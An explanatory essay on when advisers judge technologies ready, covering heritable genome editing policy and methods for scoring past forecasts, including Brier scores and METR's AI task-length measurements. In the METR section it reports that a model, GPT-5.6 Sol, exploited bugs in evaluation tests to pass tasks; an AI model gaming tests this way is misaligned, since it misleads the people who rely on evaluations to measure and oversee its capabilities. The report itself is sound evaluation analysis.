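### Heritable genome editing

Heritable genome editing means changing the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that the resulting child can pass the change on. It might spare families a serious inherited disease, but mistakes could pass to later generations, and some people would object to it even if it were safe. Advisers have mostly written about when it would be acceptable rather than when scientists would be able to do it.

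In December 2015 the American, British and Chinese science academies held an international summit in Washington. The organisers concluded that clinical use would be irresponsible "unless and until" scientists had resolved the questions of safety and effectiveness and there was "broad societal consensus" that the proposed use was appropriate. They asked for the matter to be "revisited on a regular basis". HHS had also used the phrase "on a regular basis" in 2010, and it took ten years to begin a review. The academies held a second summit after three years, so readers can infer little from the phrase alone about what will happen.

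| Date | Source | Position on clinical use |
|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | First summit | Irresponsible until it is safe and has broad societal consensus |
| February 2017 | US National Academies | Trials permissible in future, for serious diseases and under strict conditions |
| November 2018 | Second summit | Still irresponsible, but time to define a path towards trials |
| September 2020 | International commission | Not until scientists can edit embryos reliably without unwanted changes |
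| March 2023 | Third summit | "Unacceptable at this time" |

The 2017 committee asked for continuing public participation but did not make broad societal consensus a condition for trials. Some critics thought this had turned a refusal into a conditional permission. The committee's defenders could reply that nobody knew how to tell when a society had reached a consensus. The committee's own conditions were easier to check, such as the requirements that patients have no reasonable alternative and that researchers plan to follow the children and their descendants.

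In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. Doctors could already safely prevent the father from passing HIV to his children, so the experiment did not meet even the 2017 conditions.

The timing only weakly supports the idea that the 2017 report encouraged He Jiankui. Chinese investigators found that he had assembled his team in June 2016, eight months before the report, and began recruiting couples in March 2017, one month after it. They also found that he had forged an ethics approval, and Chinese rules had prohibited such work since 2003, so firmer wording from the American committee would probably not have stopped him.

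A Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison in 2019, and implanting an edited embryo has been a crime in China since 2021. Many other countries had bans before the first summit. A survey published in 2020 by the bioethicist Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that, of 96 countries with relevant policies, 75 prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo and none explicitly allowed it.

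No government has approved a trial, so advisers who wanted caution can reasonably say they got it. But the bans probably did more than the summit statements to prevent trials, and the bans rest on ethical objections as well as safety concerns. The statements may have mattered more to scientists in countries with unclear laws, where funders and journals could cite them when refusing to support such work.

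### "Not yet" or a fixed date

The summit organisers opposed clinical use for now and set conditions for allowing it later. After He Jiankui's announcement, 18 scientists and ethicists, including two pioneers of CRISPR gene editing, instead called in *Nature* for a moratorium. Under their proposal, governments would allow no clinical use for a fixed period, perhaps five years. Each country could then permit a particular use if it first gave public notice and held a wide debate.

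Setting conditions lets policy follow the evidence, whereas setting a date means guessing when the evidence will be ready. But someone has to judge whether the conditions have been met. The 2020 commission proposed an international panel of scientists to assess progress, which would help in judging safety. A panel of scientists could not declare a "broad societal consensus", however, and the organisers of the first summit did not say who would measure it or whether it meant agreement within one country or worldwide.

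A fixed-term moratorium forces governments to decide what to do when it expires. A five-year moratorium from March 2019 would have expired in March 2024. The summit's conditions had no deadline, so governments could leave them unmet indefinitely without discussing them. However, some people may take the end of a moratorium as permission to start.

The choice became more urgent in 2025, when several companies announced plans to develop embryo editing. One of them, Preventive, had raised about $30 million and said it would first study whether the technique could be made safe. Under "not yet" wording, a company has good reason to pay for research that might show it has met the conditions. Such research could be useful, but the company has an interest in the result. In May 2025 three organisations representing cell and gene therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year international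 moratorium. A typical venture capital fund lasts about ten years, so a moratorium that long would discourage most investors.

The United States has something close to a moratorium on trials of heritable embryo editing. In December 2015 Congress added a rider, a condition attached to a spending law, that stops the Food and Drug Administration from considering any trial that involves a heritable change to an embryo. The rider expires every year, but Congress has kept renewing it. A House committee had approved similar language in June 2015, before the first summit and two months after Chinese scientists reported the first editing of human embryos in a laboratory, so the summit did not cause the rider.

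The rider has to be renewed every year, which has led to some debate. In 2019 a House subcommittee dropped it from its draft, and the full committee restored it a few weeks later. In most years, though, members vote on it as one line in a large spending bill. Congress has not asked the FDA for a scientific review before each vote, and companies have little reason to prepare detailed safety evidence for an agency that can't review it.

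The rider also blocks mitochondrial donation, which lets women avoid passing on diseases caused by faults in mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy. Doctors replace the faulty mitochondria with a donor's. Mitochondria carry a little of their own DNA, so daughters born this way can pass the change on to their children.

In 2011 a panel of scientists working for Britain's fertility regulator also judged that mitochondrial donation was not ready for patients, but it listed the experiments it wanted to see first. It reviewed the results in 2013, 2014 and 2016. Parliament legalised the technique in 2015 after its own debate on the ethics, and the regulator issued the first licence in 2017. In July 2025 doctors in Newcastle reported the births of eight babies. At that time the FDA still could not consider an application for a similar trial.

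## Checking past assessments against what happened

Advisory bodies publish many more forecasts than anyone checks. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018), one of the few studies to test forecasts made decades ahead, describes such tests as "almost non-existent". A reader who has the old report can usually check its forecasts if they are clear enough to be right or wrong.

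### Turning a report into claims

To score a forecast, a reviewer needs the same event, date and probability that a minister needs, plus a source that will show whether the event happened. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), a paper on training AI models to forecast, includes question-writing instructions that require exact conditions, a date and a named source. The table applies these requirements to four statements about AI as worded in official reports.

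| Statement | Event | Date | Probability | Source that could settle it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts on FrontierMath, in the 2026 AI Safety Report | Best score reaches 75% | 2030 | 50% | Epoch AI's published scores |
| Superforecasters on faster progress, in the same report | Six years of AI advances take only two | "The next few years" | 8% | None named |
| UN panel on AI agents | Agents complete tasks that take programmers days or weeks | "Soon" | None | METR's measurements |
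| OECD paper on stalled progress | Leading systems complete four-hour software tasks about half the time, and do no better | Mid-2030 | None | METR's measurements |

Only the first statement can be scored as written. A reviewer can fill some of the gaps in the others, for instance by reading "soon" as "within a year", but should write that reading down before looking up the outcome. Otherwise it is easy to choose a reading that makes the advisers look better or worse. The reviewer should also say how many claims were too vague to score. If a report makes 50 claims about the future and only ten are clear enough to score, getting eight of those right does not mean that the advisers were right 80% of the time.

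### The Brier score

Glenn Brier, an American meteorologist, proposed the usual scoring method for weather forecasts in 1950. The reviewer codes the outcome *o* as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, then squares the gap between that and the stated probability *p*:

(*p* − *o*)².

The Brier score is the average squared difference between each forecast probability and the outcome, which is counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who is always certain and always wrong scores 1. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25.

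Suppose an advisory body gave each of ten AI milestones a 70% chance of happening by the end of 2026, and seven happened. Each milestone that happened scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09, and each that didn't scores (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49. The average is (7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49)/10 = 0.21. The body was perfectly calibrated, but its score is only slightly better than the 0.25 it would have got by answering 50% every time. Another body that gave 90% to the seven milestones that happened and 10% to the three that didn't would score 0.01. Its forecasts would also have been far more useful to ministers, because they showed which milestones to prepare for.

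Forecasters get their best expected Brier score, which is the lowest, by reporting the probability they believe. If they believe the chance is *p* but report *q*, they should expect a score of (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). They can't change the second term, and the first is smallest when *q* = *p*. Statisticians call a scoring method with this property a proper scoring rule. Counting hits is not a proper scoring rule, because someone who thinks an event is 60% likely can expect the most hits by saying it is certain.

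The Brier score is less useful for very unlikely outcomes. If a catastrophe does not happen, a forecast of 1% scores 0.0001 and a forecast of 0.01% scores almost zero, so the score barely separates two estimates that differ a hundredfold. The score also requires a number, which makes forecasts stated in words hard to assess. An IPCC author who writes "likely" may have had 66% or 95% in mind. If the event does not happen, 66% scores 0.44 and 95% scores 0.90. An advisory body that prefers words should therefore publish the number that reviewers should use for each term.

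### The FrontierMath forecasts

Bengio and colleagues cited FrontierMath forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how well people predict events. The forecasts gave even odds of a score of 55% by 2027 and one of 75% by 2030. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that the best score rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026.

The two reports may not describe the same problems. The UN panel's chart covers FrontierMath's difficulty Tiers 1 to 3, which run from undergraduate to early research level. Bengio and colleagues refer to "undergraduate-level FrontierMath problems", which could mean Tier 1 alone but probably means all three, since Epoch AI, the research group behind the test, reports them as one score. If the experts did mean only Tier 1, they were even further off, because AI systems presumably do at least as well on easier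 problems.

The best score therefore passed the experts' 2030 median about four years early. But a reviewer who scores the two forecasts as stated gets a Brier score of 0.25 for each, the same as if AI had made no progress, because a 50% forecast always earns 0.25. A well-calibrated group's medians should also be too low about half the time, so a reviewer needs the upper end of the experts' range to tell how surprised they should have been. If they gave a 5% chance to a score of 88% by the end of 2026, that forecast would earn a Brier score of 0.90.

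The two forecasts also should not count as two misses, because the same burst of progress in mathematics settled both. A forecast about whether something will happen by 2030 can be settled early only if it happens. Otherwise, it stays open until the deadline. Anyone who scores AI forecasts in 2026 will therefore see mostly the events that came early, and will conclude too readily that experts always underestimate AI. It is fairer to wait for the deadline, or to check every forecast in the set against the progress it implies by now.

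One wrong assessment about mathematics is weak evidence about other kinds of work. Bengio and colleagues noted that experts disagreed about whether progress in reasoning would carry over from mathematics and programming to fields such as law.

### Testing the OECD's stalled scenario

A scenario without a probability can't have a Brier score, but evidence can still rule it out. Hobbs and colleagues made their "Progress Stalls" scenario measurable by assuming that task lengths would level off at double their 2025 value, which for software is about four hours at a 50% success rate.

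METR estimates these lengths by giving each AI system tasks that skilled people have also done, fitting a curve to the results, and finding the task length, in human working time, at which the system succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts GPT-5 at about 2 hours 17 minutes, close to half the OECD's figure, which later systems exceeded.

| System | When METR's figure appeared | Task length at 50% success | Multiple of the four-hour plateau |
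|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 0.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4 hours 50 minutes | 1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 11.3 hours, counting cheating as failure | 2.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | About a work week | 10 |

The figure for Claude Opus 4.5 was already above the plateau two months before the OECD published its paper, though evidence collection for the paper had ended by then. METR's David Rein discusses the figure in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026).

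Several things could make the test unfair. METR changed its set of tasks in January 2026, which it acknowledged slightly changed the quantity it was estimating (METR, 2026), and it corrected a statistical mistake in March. The newsletter Understanding AI gives about three hours for GPT-5 instead of 2 hours 17 minutes. With that figure, the plateau would be six hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 would still have doubled it.

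Cheating is a more serious problem. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol exploited bugs in the tests more often than any public model it had evaluated in the same way. The estimated length of task the model could complete was 11.3 hours if METR counted those attempts as failures, 71 hours if METR discarded them and over 270 hours if METR accepted them as successes. METR considers none of these figures robust. But the 95% confidence interval for the lowest estimate is 5 to 40 hours, which is entirely above four hours.

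METR also had few long tasks, with only five of its 228 taking people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. METR treats measurements beyond that length as unreliable. Its 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), used a new set with much longer tasks. On the new figures, the length of tasks AI can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites The Information.

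*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed METR's data, using proper scoring rules to compare the estimates, and showed that equal proportional increases in task length are not equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. But the easier range ends at about half an hour, so it can't explain a rise from four hours to forty.

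The scenario as written is therefore wrong about software. The best systems of 2030 cannot fall back to four-hour tasks unless every developer withdraws its newer models. The same measurements confirm the UN panel's undated prediction that agents would "soon" complete tasks lasting days.

Someone who still expects a stall can make two arguments. Progress could stop now, at a higher level, as Hobbs and colleagues allowed. Or it could follow their "Simple AI Agents" variant of the scenario, in which systems improve at complex tasks in fields with plenty of training data, such as software, but remain poor at original thinking. They didn't specify a task length for this variant, so METR's figures can't rule it out.

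Some evidence supports the variant. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations in its November tests useful, and that the models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Ramez Naam, who criticised the International Energy Agency for expecting too little of solar power, thinks forecasters now expect too much of AI. His *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares task lengths extrapolated from benchmarks with those OpenAI and Google measured in their own work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. But OpenAI's figure rose between June and October, so Naam's comparison is a better argument against forecasts of extreme acceleration than for a stall.

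METR (2026) judged Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than an earlier model on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

Ruling out one scenario can help a government even if nobody puts odds on the rest. In the invented example of three AI policies, the small programme was sure to beat doing nothing once the chance of acceleration reached one in 12. Ruling out the stall lowers that threshold to one in 23, because the programme is more useful in all the remaining scenarios. A treasury that had hesitated because it put the chance of acceleration at only 5% would now have reason to go ahead.

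### Experts against skilled forecasters

The superforecasters put the chance of a dramatic speed-up in AI progress at 8%, while the AI forecasting experts put it at 20%. A government choosing between these estimates would want to know which group has been more accurate in the past. The Forecasting Research Institute has some evidence from a tournament it ran in 2022, in which superforecasters and specialists predicted developments in AI, climate, biology and other fields. In 2025 it compared their predictions with what had happened.

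Both groups underestimated AI. On average, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave 8.6%. Several systems did so in July 2025. The forecasts' Brier scores are 0.95 and 0.84, far worse than the 0.25 that a guess of 50% would have scored. The other three AI questions concerned tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

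| Result the groups were asked about | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics test (MATH) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| General knowledge test (MMLU) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Reading test (QuaLITY) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

A calibrated forecaster who says 2.3% should see the event happen about once in 43 such forecasts, so the Olympiad result alone is weak evidence. The four results together are stronger evidence because they all went the same way. If the questions were independent, the four results would be about 65 times as likely under the specialists' probabilities as under the superforecasters'. The questions were not independent, because faster AI progress raises every score at once, so the true ratio is much smaller, though it still favours the specialists on AI.

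That is a reason to give the 20% figure more weight than the 8%, but not to ignore the superforecasters. The two groups were about equally accurate across all the tournament's short-term questions. The institute also found no clear link between people's accuracy on those questions and their estimates of the risk of human extinction, so a minister can't use the results to decide whose estimate of a catastrophe to trust.

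*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a report on a large survey of AI researchers, cautions that its respondents are not known to be skilled at forecasting in general. In the 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues, researchers expected AI to write a good high-school essay by 2026, but chatbots could do it by 2023.

Most such surveys have different respondents each time, which makes it hard to tell whether experts changed their minds or the sample changed. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an alternative, the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys the same experts repeatedly. After a few years, reviewers will be able to see which experts revised their forecasts in the right direction, and by how much.

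### Errors in the science and errors in the assumptions

A forecast can fail because the advisers misunderstood the subject or because they assumed the wrong conditions. Climate scientists can tell these apart. In *Evaluating the performance of past climate model projections*, Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020) compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007 with the warming that followed, and ten matched the measurements. But the modellers also had to guess future emissions, which depend on economies and governments rather than physics, so a projection could be wrong even if its physics was right.

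The researchers therefore also compared how much warming each model produced for a given change in forcing, the extra energy that greenhouse gases and other influences trap. Suppose a model projected 0.3°C of warming per decade from a forcing increase of 0.6 watts per square metre, and the world warmed by 0.2°C with an increase of 0.4. The projection was 50% too high, but both ratios are 0.5°C per watt per square metre, so the model's response to forcing was right. On this test, 14 of the 17 projections agreed with the measurements. James Hansen's 1988 projection overestimated warming mainly because it assumed more methane and more of the refrigerant gases that governments later restricted to protect the ozone layer.

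Reviewers can split technology forecasts in the same way, into the effort people put in and what it achieves. The International Energy Agency could rerun an old solar power projection with the policies governments actually adopted. If the rerun matched the number of panels installed, the agency had only misjudged which policies governments would adopt. If it was still too low, the agency had misjudged how buyers respond to falling prices.

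One input to AI forecasts is computing power, and Bengio and colleagues report that the amount used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. If advisers had assumed twofold growth, a reviewer could redo their forecast with the real figure. If the new forecast matched what happened, the error would lie in the growth estimate, and the advisers should talk to more investors and chipmakers. If a gap remained, they would have misjudged what computing power can do.

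Separating errors about inputs, such as emissions or spending, from other forecasting errors works less well for technology than for climate. Warming has had little effect on emissions so far, but impressive AI systems attract money, which buys more computing power. Advisers who underestimate what AI can do will therefore underestimate spending too, and a reviewer who corrects for the spending excuses part of the original mistake. Advisers could also blame any failure on their assumptions, so they should list those assumptions when they publish. Reviewers should report the uncorrected score as well as the corrected one, because ministers have to deal with the technology that actually arrives.

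### Hit rates over decades

Long-range technology forecasts have a mixed record. Since 1971 the Japanese government has regularly asked large panels of experts when hundreds of technical advances will happen. When officials later checked the first survey's 644 topics, roughly two-thirds had come about at least in part, but fewer than a third had done so fully. The survey's hit rate therefore depends on whether partly realized advances are counted.

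In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, listed 100 innovations that they called "very likely" by the end of the century. Richard Albright's *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002) reported that reviewers judged that fewer than half had happened in time, although about 80% of those in computing and communications had. If "very likely" meant 90% and 45 of the 100 happened, the Brier score (lower is better) would be 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time.

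*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* rated forecasts from the 1990s about the technology of 2020 as quite accurate overall. It also cites a study of mental health care in which 13 of 18 predictions (72%) made in 1981 had proved right by 2011. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about 5% of the time.

Doing better than a coin toss is an easy test for expert forecasts. Reviewers should also check whether the experts did better than predicting that the future would resemble the present, which is often right. Hit rates also depend on which forecasts reviewers pick. Reviewers tend to drop vague forecasts, and the ones people remember are often famous successes or blunders. Hit rates also leave out developments the forecasters never thought of, so forecasters could be right about every prediction they made and still miss the internet. Governments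 may also help a forecast come true by funding an advance because their advisers predicted it, as the US did with the human genome.

An advisory body can avoid much of this by publishing its forecasts in a form that others can score and by naming an outsider to score them.
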